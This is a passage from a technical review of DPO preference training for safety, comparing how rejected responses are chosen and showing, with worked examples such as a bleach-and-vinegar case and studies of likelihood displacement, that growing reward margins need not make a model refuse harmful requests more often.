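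When the chosen responses were kept the same, changing the rejected responses moved the win rate of Llama instruct by 22 points. The test in the bottom row is the closest to a pure near-miss rule, and training on its pairs barely improved the models. The training loss soon stopped falling, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling the two responses apart. If scores follow a normal distribution, both responses in each pair come from roughly the top 2–3% of what the model writes, so many of the rejected ones may be as good as the chosen ones.

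These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues. For Llama instruct, the win rate changes by less than half a point between the mean and two standard deviations below it. Pan and colleagues' high-tier responses scored 2.3 points below the chosen ones on average, so their tiers may all lie in a similarly flat region. The two teams used different reward models, so an exact comparison is impossible.

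The drop at the other end, with the lowest of 200 samples, is harder to explain. Under a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, not far from the position that worked best. Xiao and colleagues think the models overfit, since these pairs produced the lowest training loss without producing the best models. Their theoretical argument is that the expected difference between the highest and lowest scores of $n$ samples grows roughly as

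$$2s\sqrt{2\log n},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation, and that a large difference saturates the DPO loss.

This argument substitutes the reward model's scores for the implicit rewards in the DPO loss. Even with that substitution, the sigmoid would not come close to saturating. Xiao and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.004 and 0.010 for two example prompts, so with 400 samples the formula gives a difference of at most 0.07, and the sigmoid of 0.07 is 0.52. Another possible explanation is that the very worst samples contain obvious failures, such as garbled or off-topic text, which a model can learn to avoid without learning much about good answers.

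Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean. With 400 samples, this gave Llama instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the lowest sample was used as the rejected response. A version that needs less computation takes the lowest of five random samples as rejected and the highest of all the samples as chosen. The lowest of five is usually only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests this makes little difference for the Llama models.

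### Mediocre chosen responses

Most recipes try to make the chosen response better than what the current model usually writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that this isn't necessary, because a model can learn from the difference between two weak responses. It cites earlier work that trained on pairs in which both responses were verifiably wrong, but the chosen one was less wrong.

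The grid from Xiao and colleagues offers some support for this idea. In one dataset, the chosen response scores at the model's average and the rejected one scores two standard deviations below it. Training on these pairs raised the win rate of Llama instruct from 23.8% to 38.8% and that of Mistral base from 6.9% to 12.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own average answers would probably have changed it very little, so much of the gain must come from the contrast with the rejected responses. Llama instruct still reached 32.2% when the chosen responses were one standard deviation below the mean and the rejected ones were the lowest-scoring samples.

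The quality of the chosen response still mattered, since moving it from the mean to the highest sample added another 9 points for Llama instruct. But rejected responses had a larger effect here than Pan and colleagues' comparison of tiers would suggest, because that comparison measured the effect of replacing one bad response with another, and every version kept some contrast.

This could be useful for safety because a developer may not have an ideal answer to every risky question. For the bleach question, she could pair "It might be worth asking a professional cleaner" with a rejected answer that recommends vinegar. The chosen answer is unhelpful, but the pair still teaches the model to avoid the dangerous one. However, the AlpacaEval results don't show whether training on such pairs makes a model safer.

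### Selecting difficult pairs

Other experiments leave the pairs in a dataset unchanged and select which ones to train on. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, treat a pair as difficult if its reward margin is small. They compute the margin with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, using its supervised fine-tuned version as the reference. They then train a different model on the tenth of the pairs with the smallest margins.

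They tested the method with DPO on four datasets, starting from the same Tulu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

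The difficult pairs beat a random tenth of the data by about one point on every dataset. They also match or beat the full dataset, but on Skywork the random tenth does too, which suggests that some of the benefit there came from training on less data.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on the selected pairs. On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two given responses, models trained on the difficult tenth did better than those trained on the random tenth or the full data for all four datasets. With Skywork, for example, accuracy was 84.5% for the difficult tenth, 77.8% for the random tenth and 80.1% for the full data. But on reasoning, the model trained on difficult Skywork pairs scored only 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the full data. The safety result is encouraging, but it only measures how well a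 model judges responses, and a model that recognises harmful responses may still write them.

The selection rule is vulnerable to wrong labels because it ranks pairs by the signed margin, and so first picks those in which the selecting model favours the rejected response. Some of these pairs will be subtle, and others will be mislabelled. The theoretical case for the method does not cover them, because it assumes that the margin is at least zero. On SHP, a reward model trained on the most difficult 5% of pairs had an overall accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the most difficult 10%. Label errors could explain the drop, but so could the smaller amount of data, and Qi and colleagues did not test a random 5%.

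*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) takes a more cautious view and is subtitled "the hidden risks of difficult examples". The poor results for near misses in Xiao and colleagues' grid also support caution.

Qi and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues appear to disagree partly because they measure difficulty differently. In Xiao and colleagues' hardest pairs, the two responses get similar scores from a reward model, so there may be little difference in quality to learn. Qi and colleagues' hardest pairs have a small margin under a tuned policy, but one response may still be much better than the other. Qi and colleagues' method also changes the prompts, chosen responses and rejected responses together, so it can't show which rejected response would work best with a given chosen one.

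### A test of harmful output

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied where the responses in safety data should come from. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then with DPO ($\beta = 0.1$) on pairs for 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They varied the source of the responses but used the same prompts each time.

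To test safety, the team gave each tuned model 100 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench set. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage rated 5, the most harmful, so lower is better. Despite the metric's name, the paper describes no jailbreak technique beyond the requests themselves.

| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own response rejected | Larger model chosen, own response rejected | Original human-labelled pairs | Best and worst from 11 models | Best and worst of own responses |
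|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 47 | 22 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 50 | 27 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30 | 33 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52 | 62 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 66 | 69 | 35 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 68 | 41 | 39 | 29 |
| Average | 54 | 55 | 26 | 22 | 14 |

For every model, pairs made entirely from its own responses gave the lowest rate. Using GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses gave rates 29 to 49 points higher. With 100 requests, a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the GPT-4o differences are much too large for that. Repeating the experiment with prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF gave the same overall pattern.

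Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to how easily the two responses can be told apart. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses, but stayed fairly high and declined slowly when the model generated both responses itself. They also trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped on the self-generated pairs. A model could therefore reduce the loss on the GPT-4o pairs by learning to recognise a writing style, and would then learn little about safety from them.

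Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the responses were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the two responses are very hard to tell apart, the difference in safety may be too small or the labels too inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern for helpfulness, with the best results between the two extremes.

Wang and colleagues could not identify which superficial features the models were using. They tried three changes to a dataset that paired human-chosen responses with the model's own, but none came close to fixing the problem. The attack success rate was 51% with the original dataset, 49% after matching the average lengths of the two responses, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores.

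Much of the difference may have a simpler explanation. In the first two data columns of the table, nobody checked which response was safer, and the model's own response was always the rejected one, even if it was a good refusal. The models had already been through safety fine-tuning, so good refusals may often have been rejected, and DPO would then have lowered the probability of refusing.

The fourth data column supports this explanation. Its pool mixes eleven models, including GPT-4o, but a reward model picks both the chosen and the rejected response. The average rate is 22%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o's unjudged answers. Restricting the pool to the model's own responses lowers the rate to 14%. About four-fifths of the total improvement therefore comes with the step that adds a judge, although that step also widens the pool. The fairest test would let a reward model choose between GPT-4o's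 response and the model's own. Wang and colleagues describe such a variant, but their results table doesn't include it.

The table also has no rates for the models before DPO, so we can't tell whether the worst datasets made the models more dangerous or only failed to make them safer. The team also reports a keyword-based attack success rate, a type of measure that usually looks for stock refusal phrases. On this measure, Mistral v0.3 scored 68% after training on its own responses and 12% after training on the mixed pool. GPT-4o's ratings put the two in the opposite order.

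### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. Wang and colleagues also compared the data sources on general benchmarks, using UltraFeedback prompts for training. For each model, average accuracy over five benchmarks varied by no more than about 2 percentage points across sources, yet the same choice of source changed attack success by tens of points when the training prompts concerned safety. A small effect on AlpacaEval is likewise weak evidence of a small effect on rare harmful answers. As the worked example with the density-ratio formula showed, two policies that are about equally helpful can differ greatly in how often they give such answers.

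Even scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable across papers. Pan and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% for the Tulu 3 model before DPO, while Qi and colleagues report 2.6% for the same model. The difference presumably comes from how the two teams generated and judged the answers. It is larger than most effects of changing the rejected responses, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

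The studies also differ in what they held fixed.

| Study | Same chosen responses throughout? | Source of responses | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, tier comparison | Yes, when varying the rejected tier | Several models | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes, within each row or column of their grid that fixes the chosen position | The model before DPO | None |
| Qi and colleagues | No, whole pairs change | Existing datasets | Reward model accuracy |
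| Wang and colleagues | No, both responses may change | Own responses, other models or people | Rate of harmful answers |

None of these studies changed only the rejected responses and then measured how often the tuned model wrote harmful responses. Such an experiment would keep the prompts and chosen responses fixed and compare random samples from the model with near misses, blatantly harmful responses and responses found by adversarial search. The rejected responses would need similar lengths and ideally the same author to separate the effects of style and content.

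Hardness and harmfulness also need separate tests. Pan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues sort responses by a single reward score, so a rambling but safe answer can score about the same as a fluent but dangerous one. A useful comparison would include rejected responses that are equally hard for the policy to separate from the chosen one, some harmful and some harmless but tedious. Without it, researchers can't attribute a gain from hard rejected responses to what those responses teach about safety, and a failure may only mean that the hard responses were too good to reject.

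## What reward margins on a fixed dataset show about safety

Training software can report the average reward margin at every step for almost nothing. To find out how often a model gives harmful answers, somebody has to generate answers and judge them. It is tempting to skip this slower test and rely on the margin, as Zou and colleagues did when they concluded that HPS reduces harmful output. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

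1. The reward margin grew on the pairs in the dataset.
2. The tuned model is therefore more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one.
3. The probability that the rejected response lost went to the chosen response, or to others that are just as safe.
4. The model has learned the same preference for other wordings and other prompts.
5. When it answers risky questions in its own words, it therefore gives harmful answers less often.

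The margin measures only the first of these.

### The case for the inference

The argument holds in some cases. If a model could give only two answers to a question, one safe and one harmful, a growing margin would always make the safe one more likely, because the two probabilities must add up to one.

The argument also applies to real models, which have countless possible answers, if the margin holds between *every* safe answer and *every* harmful one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.03 multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{10.3}$, or about 30,000. If every such pair had this margin, a model that gave safe answers to 1% of dangerous requests would now give them to 99.7%.

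The derivation of DPO gives some reason to hope for this. At the exact optimum, under the ideal conditions described earlier, the implicit reward equals the annotators' reward apart from a constant for each prompt. If the annotators always rate safe answers higher, the policy's implicit reward would then also be higher for safe answers.

Some experimental evidence also supports this. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. Early in training, its answers won more comparisons as it got better at ranking the training pairs.

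### Which response is more likely

As in the bleach example, a model can still favour the rejected response when the margin is positive. Write $c$ for the head start of the rejected response, $\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$. After training,

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{m}{\beta} - c.$$

These quantities are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.03 is a shift of 10.3 nats. If a refusal's log-probability started 25 nats below that of a harmful answer, it is still 14.7 nats below after the shift, and the model is about 2.4 million times as likely to write the harmful answer.

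Chen and colleagues state this condition in terms of the loss, which must be at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ on a pair for the policy to rank that pair correctly. The table gives the required loss at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Head start of the rejected response (nats) | Margin needed to catch up | Loss at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 10.3 | 1.03 | 0.305 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
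| 50 | 5.0 | 0.007 |

*Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive margin, while *ranking accuracy* is the share in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. The refusal whose log-probability is still 14.7 nats below the rejected response's counts as correct for reward accuracy and wrong for ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since users get responses sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference.

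Well-known tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm's validation set, four such models scored 40–42%, or 53–54% after an adjustment for length. With perfect optimization on accurate preference data, most of them would have scored well over 90%. Length explains part of the shortfall, because longer responses have lower probabilities and chosen responses tend to be longer.

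The training runs are more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues applied DPO to three models on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. By the time the 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

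Ranking accuracy doesn't measure safety either. A model may refuse nearly every dangerous request in a dozen words and still give a particular 60-word refusal less probability than a five-word harmful answer. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, since in their results it kept rising later in training while the model's win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still improving during that time. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired before preference training.

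### When both responses lose probability

A margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected response's falls by 25, the gap between them grows by 20 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward margin grows by 2.0 and the loss falls to 0.127.

Suppose the model initially gives the chosen warning about bleach with probability 0.60, the rejected vinegar answer with probability 0.30, and all other answers with a combined probability of 0.10. After these changes, the chosen warning has a probability of 0.004, the rejected answer has almost none, and the other answers have 0.996. The margin is 2.0 whether those other answers reword the warning, in which case training has done no harm, or reword the vinegar recommendation, in which case the model has become far more dangerous.

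In likelihood displacement, the chosen response becomes less probable during training even as its reward margin over the rejected response grows. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

Earlier papers attributed the fall in the chosen response's probability to limited model capacity, the number of training pairs or tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

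| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes". When Llama 3 was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", it only shifted to other spellings of the right answer. Models that skipped supervised fine-tuning gave similar results.

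### Why similar pairs cause displacement

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of a vector for the text so far (the hidden embedding) and a vector for the word (its unembedding). In the analysis of Razin and colleagues, training on a pair of one-word responses moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. This raises the score of any word whose vector points in that direction, whether or not it resembles the chosen word.

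An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can go wrong. The word vectors stay fixed, and the difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). The training step moves the text's vector by half that difference.

| | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vector | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−4, −1) |
| Change in score | +1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Probability before | 0.100 | 0.850 | 0.050 |
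| Probability after | 0.698 | 0.295 | 0.006 |

The margin has grown by 1 nat, as intended. But "Never" was a stronger version of "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moved it towards "Yes".

In Ren's calculation, the squeezing effect disappeared when both pushes acted in the same context, but that calculation let each word's score move independently. In a real model, one vector affects all the scores, so the chosen word can lose probability even when both pushes act in the same context.

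For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A high CHES score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability during training. The experiment testing this used sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score, with a separate training run on each set. The chosen responses gained probability at the lowest level and lost more at each higher level. Edit distance, a measure of how much the wording differs, did not predict this loss. A near miss that HPS picks for its similar reward therefore need not have a high CHES score.

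### A drop in refusals

Razin and colleagues then studied safety training with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models already trained to refuse many unsafe requests. For each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label. They trained with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

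The only purpose of this training was to make the models refuse more. The loss fell, but Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on the test prompts. Anyone watching only the loss or the margin would have thought the training was working.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training to prefer one refusal to another resembles training to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability that refusals lost moved to answers that complied. Responses from the model itself gave the lowest rates of harmful answers in *More is Less*, so their source alone doesn't explain the problem. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers, refusal rates fell in both cases.

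Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. The adjustment corrects for the plain score's tendency to be higher when the rejected response is longer. The pairs kept were mostly one refusal and one compliant answer. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on responses from a range of other models, with labels from human raters, avoided displacement altogether.

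The comparison doesn't include a control trained on a random 5% of the pairs, so some of the benefit of filtering could come from training on less data. Less data could explain a smaller drop but is unlikely to explain a rise. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement always happens, and they note that DPO has improved many models in ordinary use.

### Later work on displacement

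Later papers mostly accept that displacement is a problem and look for fixes. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training with methods like DPO, attributes displacement to the structure of those methods' gradients. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts the Gemma result and links displacement to noisy pairs, in which the two responses are similar and the preference between them is weak. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a modified loss, SquaredPO, and tests its resistance to displacement on summaries of Reddit posts, which provide little evidence about refusals.

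Capping the margin doesn't seem to be enough. According to *Suan*, a variant of DPO called IPO keeps the margin from growing without limit, yet Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO in their one-word experiment.

Kim and colleagues suggest that another mechanism, which they call semantic spillover, may contribute to displacement. In their test, one training step on an isolated pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but it also made responses similar in meaning more likely. The two accounts are compatible, since a step on an isolated pair can make the chosen response more likely when the pair is dissimilar enough.

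Ren and Sutherland also saw chosen responses lose probability in their DPO runs, as did Mouiche and Bahi, so displacement is well supported. But no one seems to have independently replicated the fall in refusals, and the estimate of its size comes from one team's experiments with two models.

### New wordings and new prompts

Even if the chosen response gains probability, the dataset contains only some answers to some questions, and the tuned model will write others. Researchers can test how far the learned preference extends by checking whether the better of two new responses has the higher implicit reward.

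*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) compared DPO's implicit rewards with separate reward models trained on the same pairs. The experiments trained three models, with 2 or 7 billion parameters, separately on each of three preference datasets. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate, with the separate reward model more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data in this way, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

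One of these settings kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used responses written by a different model, which resembles what happens when a tuned policy writes its own answers. The implicit reward was again less accurate, though the gap was modest. The gap also affected further training. After two more rounds of DPO, a 2-billion-parameter model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 13.9% when a separate reward model labelled the new pairs and 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

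Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the implicit reward's weakness to its dependence on specific wording. A separate reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, which captures much of the response's meaning. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of specific words, so training can raise it for one sentence without raising it for another that means the same.

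Their clearest test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses by hand as the chosen responses and four disagreeing ones as the rejected responses. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models' accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit rewards' accuracy fell to 2%.

That is much worse than guessing. Relative to the reference policy, training had moved the models towards the disagreeing paraphrases. For the bleach question, a model might learn to prefer "Don't add anything" to "Add a cup of white vinegar", giving a large margin on the original pair, while shifting from "Use the bleach on its own" towards "Pour in some vinegar".

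This was an extreme case because the training data contained only eight different responses. When the team trained six models on UltraFeedback, the implicit rewards were usually less accurate than the separate reward models on paraphrased and translated responses, but at least as accurate on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues, however, found the implicit reward weaker when they moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. The weakness on new wordings is therefore better established than a general weakness on new topics.

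A model can also rank new responses correctly without being able to generate correct ones. Razin and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model descriptions of graphs. The chosen response listed a graph's points in an order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits each point once and returns to the start, while the rejected response gave an order that doesn't. The implicit reward was higher for the correct response in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model generated no correct cycles, even for graphs in the training set.

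They prove a general version of this result. An implicit reward can separate every correct response from every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For $\delta = 1.03$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 30,000, so correct responses with an initial total probability of one in a billion would still be rare. Refusals rarely start out that unlikely, so a different explanation is needed when a model separates refusals from harmful answers in training but still never refuses.

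### A larger margin and no refusals

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report such a case in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. Manacá is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its developers tried three times to train it with DPO to refuse harmful requests. In the second attempt, the chosen response was a good refusal and the rejected one was a harmful answer the model had given. They trained in two separate rounds with $\beta = 0.1$.

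| Training steps | Implicit reward of chosen response | Margin | Reward accuracy on training pairs | Refusals on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | about 0 | about 0.006 | 0.56 | No effect |
| 153 | +0.85 | 1.03 | about 1.0 | 0 of 16 |

After the longer round, the model correctly separated the preferred and rejected responses in nearly every training pair, but it refused none of the 16 harmful requests kept out of training. Menezes and colleagues also report 0 of 4 for the model's training prompts, which apparently means it refused none of those either.

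Likelihood displacement can't explain this. The chosen refusals had gained 8.5 nats of log-probability on average, which makes a typical one about 5,000 times as likely as before. The rejected answers had lost only 1.8 nats, so they were still about a sixth as likely as before.

Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to the way training software calculates the margin. For each response in the dataset, the software records the probability the model gives each word, given the response's preceding words. When the model writes freely, it must choose the first word itself. Suppose refusals begin with "Sorry" and harmful answers with "Sure". Training might raise the probability of "Sorry" from 0.1% to 1%, a gain of 2.3 nats, and add another 6.2 nats to the rest of the refusal once "Sorry" is in place. The total would match the 8.5 nats observed, but the model would still start almost every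 answer with "Sure" and rarely produce the refusal it had learned. This explanation is plausible, but the published figures don't include the first-word probabilities that would confirm it.

The result is striking, but it comes from only 16 prompts. For zero successes in $n$ trials, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from 0 to $3.84/(n + 3.84)$, which puts the upper end here at 19%. The test rules out a model that usually refuses, but not one that has learned to refuse one request in ten.

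Menezes and colleagues also call the margin "perfect", but only the accuracy was perfect. A margin of 1.03 corresponds to a 74% chance that the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one. The loss on such a pair is still 0.305, so longer training might have changed the model's behaviour. The result also comes from a single run with an earlier version of one small model.

### What margins are useful for

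A margin that doesn't change during training is good evidence that the training has failed. After the 24-step round, the Manacá model had a margin of 0.006 and an accuracy close to chance, which already showed that it had learned almost nothing from its pairs and gave little reason to expect safer answers. Negative margins after training, like those of HPS on PKU-SafeRLHF, are also a reason to check the data and settings for faults.

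Margins can also help compare training runs on the same pairs, provided the runs use the same reference policy and the same $\beta$. But the run with the larger margin may not give the better model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the log-ratio of the rejected response by a number $f$ slightly below 1, which weakens the push against it. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again standing for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, one step of this method changes the chosen response's log-probability, compared with a step of DPO, by an amount proportional to

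$$(1-f)\; g_w \cdot g_l.$$

This is positive when the two responses pull the parameters in similar directions. The corresponding effect on a smoothed version of reward accuracy is proportional to

$$(1-f)\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big),$$

which is usually negative. On test pairs from UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues found the first expression positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second negative for 81.7%. Raising the chosen response therefore tends to cost some margin. Even so, they report better results than DPO on MT-Bench and in comparisons of answers, which measure general quality and not safety.

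Calculating margins on pairs held out of training helps check for memorization. If the margin grows on the training pairs but not on the held-out pairs, the model has learned particular responses and little else. But held-out margins don't rule out displacement. Yang and colleagues found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses on test pairs too. Developers should therefore report the changes in log-probability separately for chosen and rejected responses, which requires no extra computation.

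A developer could paraphrase the held-out responses and recalculate the margins to see whether the model has learned more than the original wording. She could also separate the pairs in which only one response is safe from those in which both are, because a growing margin between two refusals does not show whether the model will refuse. This second check needs a safety label for every response. *Suan* describes SafeDPO, a method that already adds such labels to the data.

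### Measuring safety directly

To measure safety, a developer has to run the tuned model on a stated set of prompts and count the harmful responses. The developer should also report the number of prompts, an uncertainty interval, the sampling settings and the judging method. Running the reference policy on the same prompts shows whether training changed the rate of harmful responses.

After DPO failed, Menezes and colleagues fine-tuned the version of Manacá they eventually released directly on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data. They tested it on 218 harmful requests held out of training. The model refused about 1–3% of them before this fine-tuning and 97.2% afterwards, with an interval of 94.1% to 98.7%. This is strong evidence that the final model refuses such requests far more often, but it is not a fair comparison between fine-tuning and DPO, because the DPO runs used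 other data and mostly an earlier model.

A refusal rate can be misleading without a matching test on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. The final Manacá model wrongly refused 17 of 184 legitimate requests (9.2%). One comparison model also wrongly refused 17, but none were the same requests, so different users would get no help from each model.

The judging method also needs checking. An automatic rule classed six of the 218 answers to harmful requests as something other than refusals. Human readers found that four of the six were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure. That puts the rate of harmful compliance at 0.5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1% to 2.6%.

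Judge models have their own problems. In a separate benchmark with six safety questions, the judge model gave no score for two of them, whatever the answers contained. The average was therefore based on only four questions, with no indication that two were missing. Menezes and colleagues also cite a study of 400 harmful requests in which changing the judge's instructions moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. An interval based only on the number of prompts doesn't include that source of error, so two models' rates are comparable only if the same judge scored both with the same instructions.

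## Data coverage assumptions and how they fail

A tuned model can write far more responses than any preference dataset contains. Guarantees about DPO therefore depend on assumptions about *coverage*, meaning how much probability the data's sampling distribution assigns to the responses a policy may produce.

### Three responses, two of them compared

Suppose the bleach question has only three possible answers: the safe warning, the suggestion to call a professional cleaner, and "Vinegar is safe". The reference policy gives each of the first two answers half the time and never gives the third. Every pair in the dataset compares the warning with the cleaner answer, and annotators prefer the warning 90% of the time. The table shows two policies that DPO could return at $\beta = 1$.

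| | Warning | Cleaner | Vinegar | Margin | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy P | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.197 | 0.325 |
| Policy Q | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.325 |

The loss depends only on the odds between the warning and the cleaner answer, which are 9 to 1 under both policies. Both reach the lowest possible loss, and no amount of similar data would distinguish them. Yet policy Q recommends vinegar in 90% of its answers. Policy Q also shows likelihood displacement, since the warning's probability fell from 0.50 to 0.09 while its margin over the cleaner answer grew.

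The objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO distinguishes the two policies. Its KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, and it is infinite for policy Q because Q can recommend vinegar and the reference never does. The DPO loss measures movement away from the reference only on responses in the dataset, which don't include vinegar, so it doesn't penalize Q for recommending it. A real language model gives every response some probability, however small, so the KL penalty would be finite, but the two policies would still have the same DPO loss.

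### Four ways to state coverage

Let $d(x)$ be the distribution of prompts in the dataset and $\mu(y \mid x)$ the distribution of responses. Most of the theorems below assume that $\mu$ is the reference policy, so both responses in each pair are sampled from it.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use two conditions. The stronger one, *global coverage*, requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

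$$\max_{x,y:\; d(x)>0}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{glo}}.$$

Every response that any policy could produce, good or bad, must have a reasonable chance of appearing in the data. A probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$ is enough.

*Coverage within a KL ball* applies the same limit to fewer policies. For a given radius $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$\max_{x,y:\; d(x)>0}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\varepsilon} \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ with } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon.$$

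Only responses that a policy near the reference might write now need coverage.

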